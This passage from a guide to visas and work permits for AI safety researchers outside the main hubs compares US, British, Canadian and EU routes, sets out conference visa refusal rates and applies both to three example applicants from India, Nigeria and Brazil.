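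On September 18 Trump extended the proclamation for another year, to September 2027. The extension did not override Sorokin's order, but it means the payment could return quickly if the government wins. Around October 1 a third judge, in California, ruled against the government. Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies* reports that the judge threw out the policies agencies had used to carry out the proclamation, because the agencies had broken rulemaking procedures. Opponents therefore have a second ruling to rely on if they lose in Boston, although the government could try to fix the procedural fault by starting again with a proper consultation.

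In December 2026, employers should not have to pay unless a higher court intervenes, but the appeals are still a serious risk for anyone planning a move. The law firm Fredrikson does not expect the Boston court to reach a final decision until 2027, and expects the government to go to the Supreme Court if it loses. The Chamber of Commerce's appeal in Washington could also lead to a conflicting judgment.

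How this uncertainty affects employers depends on whether they are exempt from the lottery. An exempt university or research nonprofit can file now, while the order stands. A company must wait for the March lottery and cannot file until April 2027, when the extended proclamation will still have more than five months left. A cautious company might ask a candidate abroad to start remotely, or hire someone already in the US instead.

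### The O-1A

The O-1A visa is for people with "extraordinary ability" in science, education, business or athletics. It has no lottery, and the $100,000 payment never applied to it. An employer or agent can file at any time, and for about $3,000 extra USCIS will respond within 15 business days. That response may be a request for more evidence, and gathering the evidence for the initial filing often takes months.

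An applicant without a prize on the level of a Nobel must meet at least three of eight criteria:

- Nationally or internationally recognized awards
- Membership of associations that require outstanding achievement
- Articles about the person in major media or professional publications
- Judging the work of others
- Original contributions of major significance
- Scholarly articles
- An essential role at a distinguished organization
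- High pay

Researchers can often meet two of these quite early, because conference papers can count as scholarly articles and reviewing papers for a conference can count as judging. The third, a major contribution, is usually harder to prove. Acceptance at a good conference is not enough, so the lawyer has to show that others use the paper's method or build on its result. Letters from independent experts help, especially if they explain what changed because of the work. For an engineer who publishes little, high pay and an essential role may be easier to prove.

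USCIS approved more than 90% of O-1 petitions in the years up to 2025. The share of all AI safety researchers who would qualify may be lower, because lawyers turn away weak cases and employers rarely pay to prepare a petition they expect to lose. Consular and border officers can also refuse someone whose petition was approved, even if that person already has a job and a home in California. An O-1A holder with an expired visa should therefore talk to a lawyer before leaving the country for a conference or a family visit.

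### Green cards without an employer

The EB-1A uses a similar test to the O-1A but leads to permanent residence. Applicants can file for themselves, without a job offer, and must meet three of ten criteria. USCIS officers then consider whether the whole record shows that the person is among the small percentage at the top of their field, so a researcher can meet three criteria and still be refused. Having held an O-1A helps an applicant prepare, but it does not bind the officer who decides the green card.

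USCIS approved roughly two-thirds of EB-1A petitions in mid-2025 and has since refused a growing share. An applicant with a borderline case may do better to spend another year collecting evidence before filing, although anyone refused can apply again.

The EB-2 green card is for people with an advanced degree, a bachelor's degree and five years of increasingly responsible experience, or "exceptional ability". It normally requires an employer to test whether an American could do the job. Applicants can get a national interest waiver of this requirement by showing that their proposed work has substantial merit and national importance, that they are well placed to do it, and that waiving the usual requirements would, on balance, benefit the US.

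AI safety researchers can reasonably argue that their field matters nationally, but officers want to know about the applicant's own project. A plan to "work on AI safety" is much weaker than a plan to develop a particular test that laboratories or agencies have said they need. Approval rates for these waivers fell from roughly four in five in fiscal 2023 to little more than half by mid-2025.

For an extra fee of about $3,000, USCIS will respond to an EB-1A petition within 15 business days and to a waiver petition within 45. Approval only gives the researcher a place in line for a green card, which can take many more months, or many years for people from countries with long queues.

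### Restrictions by nationality

Country of birth matters more for green cards than for any other route. People born in any one country can normally receive no more than 7% of employment green cards in a year, and Indian demand is far above that. In December 2025 the government was processing Indian EB-2 cases from 2013 and Indian EB-1 cases from 2022. The queue moves unevenly, so someone who applies today could wait more or less than the 12 years for EB-2 or three for EB-1 that these dates suggest. But a national interest waiver is unlikely to get an engineer born in India a green card soon. A successful petition still holds a place in the queue and can let an H-1B worker stay past the usual six years.

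Indians have also faced delays at the consulate. In December 2025 the State Department began reviewing the social media accounts of H-1B applicants, and consulates in India postponed many interviews by months. Applicants must now normally apply in their country of residence or citizenship, so they cannot easily avoid a local backlog by booking an interview elsewhere.

For Nigerians, the travel ban is the main barrier. The version that took effect on January 1, 2026 covers 39 countries in full or in part. It suspends new immigrant, visitor, student and exchange visas for Nigerians, including the F-1 and J-1. It does not suspend the H-1B or O-1A, but it requires consulates to shorten how long those visas remain valid. The ban has narrow exceptions, including one for people who travel on a passport from a country outside the ban. India and Brazil are not on the list.

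USCIS had separately frozen applications from nationals of 39 countries. A court ended that freeze nationwide in June 2026, according to Grossman Young's *Major Litigation Update*. The ruling did not lift the travel ban, so a Nigerian abroad with an approved petition still needs a type of visa that consulates can issue.

Brazilians face a narrower problem. In January 2026 the State Department stopped issuing immigrant visas to nationals of 75 countries, including Brazil and Nigeria but not India, saying it wanted to keep out people who might depend on public benefits. The pause affected people abroad, who need an immigrant visa to complete a green card application, but it did not cover temporary visas such as the J-1, F-1 and H-1B. A court struck down the pause in August, but applicants were still waiting in October.

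### Which routes Sandhya, Tunde and Lívia have

Sandhya's most direct route is an H-1B from a large AI company. She would need an offer by about February 2027 to enter the March lottery, and could start in October if she won. At Level IV, her chance might be between about 39% and 64%, depending mostly on how many others register. If the $100,000 payment came back into force before the company filed, it would apply to her because she lives in Bengaluru. A rich laboratory might pay it for an engineer it badly wanted, but a small employer almost certainly would not.

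A research nonprofit that is exempt from the lottery would give her better odds and an earlier start. A J-1 through MATS is also possible, and the two-year rule should not apply to her unless a government pays for the exchange. With only one workshop paper, she is not yet a strong candidate for an O-1A. Her seven years of experience may qualify her to seek a national interest waiver, but the wait would be very long and filing could complicate the J-1, so she should decide whether to pursue the J-1 before she files.

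Tunde cannot get a J-1 or F-1 visa while the travel ban remains in its present form, which rules out a MATS place in Berkeley and an American doctorate. He also cannot get a green card for now, because the ban would still suspend his immigrant visa even if the 75-country pause had fully ended.

A university-sponsored H-1B may be his best way to work in the US, probably in a research post after he finishes his doctorate. It would avoid the lottery and, at present, the $100,000 payment. He is less likely to get an O-1A. His three papers would help with one criterion, and he can start on another from Lagos by reviewing for conferences. He would still need solid evidence for a third, such as other teams using his tests in Yoruba or Nigerian Pidgin. Until then, the remote place at MATS would not require him to enter the US.

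Lívia can apply for temporary visas, but she may not fit the J-1 categories for beginners. She graduated in 2025, so the 12 months in which she could qualify as an intern have ended or will soon, and her six-month internship is too short to qualify her as a trainee. A fellowship would have to place her as a scholar, which is harder with a bachelor's degree and no publications.

An American master's degree would solve more of her problems than any other route. It would give her permission to work for at least a year, and for two more if the degree counted as science or mathematics, as some economics degrees do. She could then apply for GovAI's fellowship in Washington and enter the H-1B lottery with an American advanced degree. But $5,000 would not cover the first year, so she would need a large scholarship. It would also be an expensive way to find out whether policy research suits her.

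## Getting permission to work in Britain, Canada or the European Union

Britain is the obvious alternative to the United States, because London is the other hub and employers there can sponsor a foreigner without entering a lottery. A researcher can go for up to six months as a visitor or get a visa that allows work. Visiting is cheaper and faster, but the rules on what counts as work are open to dispute, and several fellowships are borderline cases.

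### What a visitor to Britain may do

The Home Office's *Immigration Rules Appendix V* bars visitors to Britain from taking a job, working for a British organization or doing an internship, even an unpaid one. A separate list of permitted activities, *Immigration Rules Appendix Visitor*, allows academics, scientists and researchers to collaborate with others, and to do research either for a project related to their job abroad or "independently". The University of Oxford reads the rules, which changed in January 2024, as allowing collaborative research on visits of less than six months.

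| Plan | Can a visitor do it? |
|---|---|
| Attend a conference or job interview | Yes |
| Do independent research | Yes, if they are an academic, scientist or researcher |
| Do research at a British university as part of a foreign degree | Yes, if both universities agree and the student is not an employee |
| Take a course | Yes, normally at an accredited institution |
| Volunteer for a registered charity | Up to 30 days |
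| Work remotely for a foreign employer | Only alongside another main purpose |
| Do a job or internship for a British organization | No |

Visitors to Britain generally cannot accept payment from a British source for their activities there, apart from reasonable travel and living expenses. The rule does not cover a stipend from abroad, but visitors still cannot do a prohibited activity, such as an internship in London, even if a foundation in California pays for it. A host may provide travel and housing if it has a genuine professional relationship with the visitor.

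A doctoral student can spend up to six months at a British university, but can go to a research institute only if it has a formal partnership with a university. Most AI safety nonprofits would not qualify. An intensive course at an unaccredited nonprofit has a similar problem, though a short one might count as a workshop. Workshops became a permitted activity in September, according to the Home Office's *Explanatory memorandum to the statement of changes in Immigration Rules* (2026).

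Someone with a remote job cannot count on being able to spend a season at a shared office in London as a visitor. The Home Office (2026) tells its officials to expect visitors who work remotely to stay for less than a month in most cases. If a visitor could not afford the trip without the remote income, officials should treat the work as the trip's main purpose.

Indians and Nigerians need a visa before they travel, and the standard wait for a decision is three weeks. Brazilians can normally get an electronic authorization and then ask for entry when they arrive, but they face the same limits on what they can do.

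### Whether a London fellowship counts as work

MATS gives no visa support for London, so fellows who use its office there as a fallback have to work out for themselves whether they can enter as visitors.

MATS fellows can arguably take part in Britain as visitors. MATS describes its stipend as a private grant for independent research, and each fellow has their own project. The program lasts 12 weeks, well under the six-month limit for visitors. If the American nonprofit pays the stipend, the ban on payment from British sources should not apply.

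But fellows commit to 40 hours a week, work with a mentor and are expected to attend most of the program's events. An officer could see this as a placement with an organization in London. The argument is weakest for a fellow whose project contributes directly to a British employer's work, since visitors cannot fill a role for that employer.

Payment is a harder question at Pivotal, whose fellows also come as visitors. Fellows receive a stipend on top of travel, meals and help with housing, so the stipend is difficult to describe as expenses. They should ask which legal entity pays it and from which country. LASR Labs and GovAI avoid these questions by bringing fellows in on temporary work visas.

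The rules require visitors who are employed and paid abroad to stay employed and paid there, so unpaid leave could be a problem. A fellow who has resigned has less evidence to show an officer who doubts that they will go home. It is worth getting a letter from the program that describes the project and the source of the money, and having a British immigration lawyer check it, before buying a ticket.

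Visitors can attend job interviews, but if they get an offer they must leave and obtain a work visa before starting.

### Global Talent: a visa without an employer

Britain's Global Talent visa suits researchers best because it requires no job offer or minimum salary, and holders can change employers freely. Most applicants first need an endorsement from the approved body for their field. Tech Nation endorses applicants in digital technology, including AI. According to the British Academy's *Global Talent Visa*, engineers apply to the Royal Academy of Engineering, natural and medical scientists to the Royal Society, and people in the humanities or social sciences to the British Academy itself.

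Tech Nation endorses both leaders and potential leaders. The government's *Work in the UK as a leader in digital technology* says potential leaders usually have less than five years' experience in technology. Both groups must show that others have recognized their talent in the past five years and meet at least two further criteria. Published research can satisfy one of these, and others include innovating as an employee in a new field and contributing to the sector outside work, such as by mentoring.

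The Home Office's *Global Talent caseworker guidance* (2025) lists the evidence: a CV, letters from three well-established organizations with expertise in digital technology, and up to 10 other documents. Tech Nation usually takes five to eight weeks to decide. The letters may be the hardest evidence to get for someone far from the hubs.

University researchers often have an easier route. *Work in the UK as a researcher or academic leader* says that people with an eligible job at an approved institution will get a decision on their endorsement within about a week. The government simplified the test in March 2026, and the Home Office's *Explanatory memorandum to the statement of changes in the Immigration Rules* (2026) says that it now covers any PhD-level job at those institutions if the job has research as a primary function or involves research leadership. A new postdoctoral researcher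 could therefore qualify without being well known.

People working on a grant from an approved funder at an approved host have another fast option, described in *Getting a Global Talent visa to do research in the UK* by UKRI, the government's main research funder. The University of Bath's *Applying for a Global Talent visa* says they need a doctorate or equivalent research experience, which can come from industry. Researchers without a suitable job, grant or fellowship can ask one of the academies for a full peer review, with a CV and a letter from an eminent person in Britain.

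The list of approved hosts for the Global Talent visa is growing and now includes research companies such as AstraZeneca and Jaguar Land Rover (Ingham, 2026, *More than 100 companies added to Global Talent visa host list*). An AI safety nonprofit that is not on the list can nominate itself, which could help every foreign researcher it later wants to host.

The route may change again. The Migration Advisory Committee's *Talent routes review* (2026), published on November 17, covers this visa and the one for founders.

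### Other British work visas

For most private-sector jobs, the usual route is a Skilled Worker visa. The employer needs a sponsor license, and the job must normally be at graduate level. Since July 2025 the ordinary minimum salary has been £41,700 or the going rate for the occupation, whichever is higher. Workers under 26 and some recent graduates can qualify with less. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Budget unveils reforms to create Europe's 'most pro-business migration system'* reports that the October 2026 Budget announced changes to the thresholds, so applicants may want to check the current figure before negotiating pay. An AI company's salary for an engineer would probably be well above the minimum, but a small nonprofit's might fall below it.

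The High Potential Individual visa is for people who graduated in the past five years from a listed university outside Britain. They need no job offer and can stay for two years, or three with a doctorate. In late 2025 the government doubled the list of universities. *Statement of Changes to the Immigration Rules*, by the immigration lawyers' association ILPA, says the government expected the number of people using the route to rise from 2,000 to 4,000 a year. The yearly limit is 8,000 applications. The list follows global rankings, so it favors people who studied in rich countries. A Kenyan with a recent degree from Stanford could get the visa, while an equally good graduate of the University of Nairobi could not.

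Government Authorised Exchange is a temporary visa for approved research, training and work experience schemes. It allows stays of up to one or two years, depending on the scheme. One scheme covers research in five technologies that the government considers critical, including AI. A fellowship needs an approved sponsor to bring people in, so applicants cannot choose this visa on their own.

In March 2026 Britain stopped granting student visas to people from Cameroon, Sudan, Afghanistan and Myanmar, and Skilled Worker visas to Afghans. The government describes these measures as temporary. A Cameroonian researcher can still apply for a work visa.

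### What three years in Britain costs

The main expense is the health surcharge, which gives visa holders access to the National Health Service. It is £1,035 a year, and applicants must pay it in advance for the full length of the visa. People who apply from abroad for a visa of six months or less are exempt.

| Route | Backing needed | Minimum pay | Usual wait | Visa fee | Health surcharge | Worker's total |
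|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Talent, 3 years | Endorsement | None | 1 to 8 weeks for endorsement, then 3 weeks | £766 | £3,105 | £3,871 |
| Skilled Worker, 3 years | Licensed employer | £41,700 or going rate | 3 weeks | £819 | £3,105 | £3,924 |
| High Potential Individual, 3 years (doctorate only) | Listed university degree | None | 3 weeks | £880 | £3,105 | £3,985 |
| Government Authorised Exchange, 2 years | Approved scheme | Minimum wage, where it applies | 3 weeks | £340 | £2,070 | £2,410 |

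The Skilled Worker fee comes from NHS Employers' *Increases to visa fees announced* (2026), and the exchange visa fee from Morgan Smith Immigration. The waits are for applications made from abroad and exclude time spent gathering evidence. Faster decisions, where available, cost an extra £500 or £1,000, according to Mondaq's *UK visa and immigration fee changes from 8 April 2026*. The totals exclude flights, translations, language tests and lawyers' fees.

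A Skilled Worker's employer pays a further £525 for a certificate of sponsorship, plus an annual skills charge that is normally £1,320 for a large company and £480 for a small company or charity. Over three years, sponsorship costs a large employer about £4,500 and a small one about £2,000, not counting the license. Neither amount would matter much to Google DeepMind, but a nonprofit that has never sponsored anyone also has to learn the rules and keep records for the Home Office.

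Global Talent holders can choose a shorter visa to reduce the advance payment. A one-year visa costs £1,801, and they can renew it later for another visa fee. A three-month exchange visa costs £340, because the surcharge doesn't apply to a visa that short.

Older advice about settling permanently in Britain may be out of date. Global Talent visa holders endorsed by Tech Nation can apply for settlement after three years if they were endorsed as leaders, or five if they were endorsed as potential leaders. The government has been tightening the settlement rules for other workers, and its 2025 proposals would also have assessed a researcher's spouse separately. It softened parts of the plan in November 2026, but Salmon (2026), in *How earned settlement will affect UK research*, writes that the situation was still not fully clear. From March 2027, most applicants for settlement will also need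 upper-intermediate English.

### Jobs at the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is unusually open to foreigners for a body that works with security agencies. Its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* says AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas.

Other roles follow the civil service's nationality rules. Citizens of Commonwealth countries (mostly former British territories), permanent residents and some others are eligible. An Indian or Nigerian therefore meets the nationality requirement for a policy job, while a Brazilian usually does not. But AISI promises sponsorship only for technical roles, so a Commonwealth citizen may still need to get a visa another way.

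Security vetting is a bigger obstacle for newcomers. Not every role needs it, but the two lower levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and some advertisements have specified five. The highest level usually requires at least 10. A researcher arriving from abroad would have to start in a role without such a requirement, or work elsewhere in Britain first. It is better to ask about vetting before the coding tests, which can take a weekend.

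AISI staff work partly from an office in London or another government office, such as those in Edinburgh and Bristol. They can occasionally work from abroad, but not often enough to live in a city such as Lagos.

### Canada and two European routes

Canada and the EU have tried to attract people who are frustrated with American policy. In its November 2025 budget, Canada promised a faster route for people with an American H-1B visa, and C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers from abroad. In May 2025, the EU announced €500 million over three years to attract scientists. These measures mostly help people with an American visa or a strong academic record, so someone starting out in India or Africa will usually depend on the ordinary work routes.

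Canada's Global Talent Stream is for employers hiring in certain technical occupations, including software engineering. The EU Blue Card is a permit for well-paid graduates, and the EU researcher permit is for people with an agreement from a research organization. Participating EU countries apply these rules slightly differently, so the table uses Germany as an example.

| Route | Backing needed | Minimum pay | Usual wait | Worker's charges for 3 years |
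|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Global Talent Stream | An employer with government approval | The going wage for the job | About 2 weeks for the employer, then 2 weeks or more for the permit | About C$240 |
| Germany, Blue Card | A job contract of at least 6 months | €50,700 in 2026, or about €45,900 for recent graduates and shortage jobs | Up to 90 days | About €175 |
| Germany, researcher permit | A hosting agreement with a research organization | Enough to live on | Up to 90 days | About €175 |

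All three are far cheaper for the worker than a British visa. A Canadian employer pays about C$1,000 for its application. Canada has no health surcharge like Britain's, although some provinces make newcomers wait for public health cover. In Germany, health insurance is deducted from monthly pay. The waiting times also exclude the wait for a consular appointment, which can take months in some cities.

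The Blue Card favors experienced engineers. Germany accepts some technology specialists without a degree if they have enough experience, and Blue Card holders can move to another participating country after a year. The researcher permit may suit someone taking a low-paid academic post, though it normally requires a master's degree or doctorate. Researchers can spend several months in another EU country as part of the same project, and they have at least nine months to look for work when the research ends.

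Individual countries have faster schemes. IO+'s *Europe becomes the new safe harbor for global AI talent* (2026) reports that Finland issues work and residence permits to specialists in 10 to 14 days on average, and that more technology workers now move from the US to Europe than in the other direction. The article is enthusiastic about Europe throughout, and the second claim covers technology workers in general, so it is poor evidence that Helsinki or Amsterdam has jobs in AI safety.

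Canada also lets some researchers work at a publicly funded university or an affiliated institute for up to 120 days a year without a permit. A doctoral student invited to Montreal could find this simpler than arranging a work permit, though most people from India, Africa and Latin America still need a visa to enter Canada.

### How much AI safety work there is

Permission to work is much more useful in a country with relevant employers. Britain has about twice as many AI safety and policy employers on the 80,000 Hours list as the rest of Europe, and most of the fellowships outside the US. Someone who loses a job in London has a reasonable chance of finding another without leaving the field.

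Canada has a smaller but well-connected community. Montreal has Mila, a large AI research institute, and LawZero, a safety nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, while Toronto has the Trajectory Labs office. The government started a Canadian AI Safety Institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Canadian work authorization would also let someone apply for Anthropic's fellowship.

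The EU has less technical safety work, spread across more cities. University groups work in Germany and elsewhere, and policy organizations in Brussels and Paris. The European Commission's AI Office is an important employer, but EU institutions normally hire only EU citizens. A foreigner with a Blue Card might therefore find a well-paid machine learning job in Berlin quite easily but struggle to find one on a safety team.

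### What Sandhya, Tunde and Lívia could do

Sandhya's best route to Britain is a Skilled Worker visa. Google DeepMind could sponsor her at any time of year, and she might start within a few months of an offer. AISI is also a realistic option if the role does not require vetting. She could pay the £3,924 from her savings, and many large employers would cover it.

The Global Talent visa is a difficult route for her because, with seven years in technology, she would probably have to apply as a leader, and one workshop paper is weak evidence that she is one. She could strengthen the case by leading an open-source safety tool or mentoring other engineers, but this isn't worth delaying job applications for. Britain also has a ballot for young Indian graduates, but at 31 she is just over the age limit.

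Canada's Global Talent Stream would suit her if a safety employer there made her an offer. Without one, she could try for permanent residence through Canada's points system, but she would have roughly 430 points, too few for most draws in 2025. She could easily get a Blue Card with a German engineering job, but that makes sense only if the job is in AI safety or she has decided she wants to live in Europe anyway.

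Tunde has a good case for a research visit. If a British university invited him to study how safety training works in Yoruba, he could spend up to six months there as part of his doctorate. The University of Lagos would have to confirm that the work was relevant to his doctorate, and the British university could cover his living costs but not employ him. He should ask whether he needs clearance under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, a security check for some foreign researchers. The University of Cambridge warns that visitors who need this clearance but arrive without it may be unable to begin their research.

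He could also argue that a London place at MATS is independent research. With three papers and a teaching post in Lagos, he is a more convincing visiting researcher than many fellows. That would still be risky for a first visa application, and a place at LASR Labs or ERA, with the program's help, would be safer.

For a longer stay, his papers would meet one of Tech Nation's criteria for a potential leader. He would also need evidence for a second criterion and letters from three established organizations, which he does not yet have. Even a one-year visa would use up most of his $2,500. The better plan is to finish his doctorate and apply for postdoctoral jobs in Britain, where he could use the fast Global Talent route and ask the university to pay. Germany's researcher permit would offer a similar route, and the 120-day rule would let him visit a group in Montreal sooner.

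Lívia can visit London without a visa, but that does not give her the right to do a fellowship there. She is not enrolled in a degree and has no research record, so she would struggle to show that she was a visiting researcher. GovAI's sponsored visa solves this problem. It would cost £340 if she paid for it herself, and the program is long enough for her to learn whether she likes the work.

Most permanent routes are premature for her. The University of São Paulo is outside the top 100 in most of the main global rankings, so she probably cannot use the High Potential Individual visa, but she should check the list for the year she graduated. She is ineligible for most policy jobs at AISI because Brazil is not in the Commonwealth. Because of her age, she could qualify for a Skilled Worker visa with a lower salary, but she would still need a policy organization willing to sponsor a beginner.

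A British master's degree takes only a year, but she would need a scholarship for it, as she would for an American one. Graduates can then stay to work without a sponsor for two years, or 18 months if they apply from January 2027, according to Travers Smith. Portugal gives Brazilians easier access to residence than most EU countries do, but it has few AI safety jobs, and a Portuguese permit would not let her take one in Brussels.

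## Traveling to conferences and short courses

For someone outside the hubs, a conference or a one-week course is usually the cheapest way to meet mentors, co-authors and employers in person. A visitor visa normally covers the trip, so the traveler doesn't need a sponsor. Even a few days can matter a good deal, because hiring managers told MATS that employers in the field rely on people they have worked with or on a trusted colleague's word. But consulates refuse many applicants, sometimes only days before the event.

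In 2026, a student in the Philippines asked for funding on Manifund, a grant-funding website, to attend the Human-Aligned AI Summer School in Prague. The student already knew the main arguments about AI risk from reading, but wanted to learn how researchers had changed their views as evidence came in. The school had offered the student a place and covered the fee and lodging, but not travel. Although a foundation was already paying for flights to Europe for an earlier event, the remaining transport came to about $561.

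### What a canceled conference did to collaboration

The best evidence on what people lose by missing a conference comes from political science. In August 2012, Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting in New Orleans with less than 48 hours' notice. The program was already public, so researchers could later identify who would have met there. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin, 2018) checked how often those people later wrote papers together and compared them with participants in earlier years. It used a similar conference in the Midwest, which went ahead as planned, to account for general changes over time.

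The cancellation cut a participant's chance of later writing with another participant by about 2.4 percentage points, or 16%. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reports 548 joint papers, 76 fewer than the 624 the researchers would have expected. The fall was clear only between people at different institutions, and it was largest among people working on the same theme. A researcher in Lagos and a possible co-author in Berkeley fit both descriptions fairly well.

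The same study suggests that the benefits of one trip are modest. A fall of 2.4 points means about one participant in 40 missed out on a co-author. Campos and colleagues found no clear fall in the number of papers participants published, probably because many wrote with somebody else instead. The share of job candidates who found academic posts that year was also the same as in the years before and after, although the canceled meeting normally hosts job interviews.

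About 81% of the people in the study worked at American institutions and had other chances to meet. Someone who can travel only once every three years might gain more from each conference, or less because it is hard to keep in touch afterwards.

### How often consulates refuse visitors

The table shows refusal rates for visitor visas. The Schengen area is a group of 29 European countries that share a short-stay visa.

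| Nationality or place of application | United States, year to September 2025 | Schengen area | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 22% | 15.8% (2025) | Visa needed |
| Nigeria | 57% | 46.7% (2025) | 30 to 38% |
| Kenya | 68% | 29.1% (2024) | Visa needed |
| South Africa | 12% | 5.3% (2025) | Visa needed |
| Brazil | 15% | No visa needed | No visa needed |
| Colombia | 33% | No visa needed | Visa needed |

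The American figures are from the US State Department's *Adjusted Refusal Rate*, which leaves out refusals that the applicant overcame within the year. The Nigerian rate rose from 46.5% the year before. The travel ban has suspended visitor visas for Nigerians, so their refusal rate is now mostly of historical interest.

For Europe, the Indian figure comes from Business Today's *Schengen nations with worst approval rates in 2025* (2026), the Nigerian one from ThisDay's *IATA* (2026), the Kenyan one from Kenyans.co.ke's *Why 29% of Kenyan Applications for Schengen Visas Are Being Rejected* and the South African one from Travel News' *SA Schengen visa demand rises*. The Indian and Nigerian figures count every application that did not lead to a visa, including withdrawn ones. This makes little difference, since the South African figure would be about 6.2% instead of 5.3% on the same measure.

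ThisDay gives the British range for Nigerian visitors and a rate of 33.1% for Nigerians across all types of British visa in 2025. Intelpoint's *Nearly 89% of UK Study Visa decisions for Africans were approved* reports that 66.5% of British decisions on African visitors in 2025 led to a visa. That average covers countries with very different rates, so it is a poor guide for a South African. Anyone planning a trip to London can look up decisions for their own nationality in the Home Office's quarterly statistics.

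Visa refusal rates for the same nationality may differ widely between destinations. The US refuses Kenyans more often than Nigerians, while the Schengen countries refuse Nigerians much more often than Kenyans. The rates also depend on who applies. The US refuses 53% of Canadian applicants, a higher rate than for Colombians, because nearly all Canadians can visit without a visa and those who need one tend to be in unusual situations.

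### Waiting times, fees and bonds

Schengen consulates usually decide within 15 days of receiving a complete application, but can take up to 45 days. Britain usually takes three weeks. Travelers can apply for a Schengen visa up to six months before the trip.

For US visas, most of the delay is the wait for an interview, which has ranged from a few days to more than a year depending on the city. The State Department publishes estimates for each consulate. Esterline (2026) warns in *Legal Immigration in Numbers* that policy changes and slowdowns have disrupted legal immigration, and that late release of data makes it hard to see how the agencies are performing. An estimate from six months ago is therefore of little use.

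A visa application costs $185 for the US, about £135 for Britain and €90 for the Schengen area, and governments keep the fee if they refuse the visa. In 2025 Congress approved an additional $250 charge for US visas, payable only when the consulate issues the visa. Applicants will need to check whether it has come into force. HelloSafe's *Schengen visa rejection rates 2025* estimates that a refused Schengen applicant loses €185 in all, including the visa center's charge, travel insurance and paperwork. HelloSafe sells insurance, and the real loss may be smaller because some insurers refund the premium after a refusal.

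Some visitors to the US must also pay a bond. In August 2025 the State Department began a trial in which consular officers could require citizens of listed countries to pay $5,000, $10,000 or $15,000 before getting a visitor visa. Visitors get the money back if they leave on time. By January 2026 the list had grown to 38 countries, many of them African, including Nigeria but not India, Kenya, South Africa, Brazil or Colombia. The list has changed several times, so travelers should check it before they pay for an interview. Most students can't afford the bond, even though it is refundable, and a host that pays $10,000 bonds for ten guests could have $100,000 tied up for months.

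### Doubt that the visitor will go home

The most common problem for visitors is convincing an officer that they will leave, which J-1 and F-1 applicants must also do. American law presumes that applicants intend to immigrate unless they prove otherwise, as Gulf News' *Top 10 Asian countries with highest US visa rejection rates, and why* explains. In a 2025 Reuters report carried by TimesLIVE, the European Commission said that consular officials in Europe also consider applicants' will to return, along with their means and the purpose of the trip.

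Visa officers look for ties such as a job or a family, and for earlier trips from which the applicant returned. A 24-year-old researcher may have neither. Talent may even count against them, since someone a Berkeley lab would like to hire has an obvious reason to stay. Applicants also need enough money for the trip, and a travel coordinator quoted by ThisDay puts the minimum for a Schengen trip at €45 to €50 a day.

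The Reuters report describes a 24-year-old Sudanese medical student who had been organizing meetings for a UN climate conference in Bonn. She submitted details of her job, studies and bank accounts, with letters of support. After nearly two months of preparation, she was refused a visa in less than 48 hours, and her appeal failed. Joseph Robert Linda, a Ugandan health advocate, raised about $4,000 from sponsors to attend an AIDS conference in Munich. Officials doubted his documents and his intention to leave Germany, and told him he had been refused a visa three or four days before the conference, too late to appeal.

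The Centre for European Reform's *Access denied* finds no evidence that making Schengen visas harder to get has reduced irregular migration. This finding supports changing the policy but is of little use to someone applying for a visa now.

### Refusals at AI events

The clearest case in machine learning is the 2018 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, in Montreal, where Black in AI, a group that supports Black researchers, held a workshop. According to the Partnership on AI's *Visa Laws, Policies, and Practices* (2019), Canada delayed or denied visas for more than half of the African invitees. Officials most often said that the applicant might not return home or that the letters of recommendation were fraudulent, though they had not checked the letters with the organizers. When NeurIPS met in Vancouver a year later, the BBC reported that Canada had again refused visas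 to more than a dozen African researchers.

The 2018 figure combines delays with refusals, so it cannot be compared with the rates in the table. It also leaves out people who never applied. Partnership on AI reports one member's concern that researchers from the Middle East were turning down American conferences because they expected to be refused visas.

AI safety events have published much less. EA Global, a conference series of the effective altruism movement where many AI safety organizations meet recruits, does not appear to publish how many of its guests fail to get visas. Organizers already know who accepted an invitation, who asked for a visa letter and who came, so they could count these failures by nationality if they added one question to a form. Without that count, nobody can tell whether visa problems keep 5% or 30% of Indian guests from attending an AI safety conference in London.

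### What applicants and organizers can do

Nobody seems to have tested any of the usual remedies against a comparison group, but some address the reasons officials give more directly than others.

Sending an invitation letter early takes little effort and mainly prevents delay. If a conference accepts papers ten weeks before it opens, a letter sent on acceptance comes too late for someone whose consulate has a four-month queue. Organizers could instead send the letter when the researcher submits a paper, and say that the invitation depends on acceptance. The letter should explain the event in words that a non-technical official can follow, as Partnership on AI recommends. For example, "mechanistic interpretability" could become "studying how AI systems reach their answers".

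A funding letter shows who will pay for the flight, room and meals, but not that the applicant will go home afterward, and his application failed despite Linda's $4,000. To show that they will return, applicants need evidence from their own country, such as proof of enrollment with a date for the next term, a letter from an employer approving leave, or stamps from earlier trips. It helps if the dates agree. A student who requests a 30-day visa for a four-day conference may be asked why they need the extra time.

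Organizers can also contact the host government well in advance. Partnership on AI suggests sending a description of the event, the number of guests and a copy of the invitation letter. This could have prevented at least the Montreal refusals in which officials mistook invitation letters for forgeries. It is less likely to persuade an officer who believes the letter but doubts that the guest will leave.

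People can apply again after a refusal, but they should have something new to show. Envoy Global's *FY 2024 Visa Adjudication Trends* reports that about 3.89 million applications for temporary American visas ran into a legal obstacle in fiscal 2024, and only about 18% of those succeeded. Many of the successful applications had probably just been missing documents that the applicant could supply.

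People who can't travel usually join online. Linda took part in the Munich conference that way, but pointed out that many people lack the stable, affordable internet it requires. Online attendees also miss most of the chance conversations.

### Choosing a venue

Only moving the event can remove the visa problem completely. The organizers of ICLR, another large machine learning conference, chose Ethiopia for 2020 so that African researchers could attend. The pandemic forced that meeting online, but ICLR met in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2023. Rwanda gives visitors of every nationality a visa on arrival, and Indians, Nigerians, Kenyans and South Africans can normally enter free for 30 days. In 2026 ICLR met in Rio de Janeiro, where Brazilians and Colombians could attend without a visa but Indians, Nigerians and Kenyans needed one.

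Moving a conference to another country does not help if that country is just as strict about visas. The International AIDS Society told Reuters that it had been switching its host city since 2023, after visa problems kept many delegates out of its 2022 conference in Canada. One of the new host cities was Munich, but Germany refused Linda a visa.

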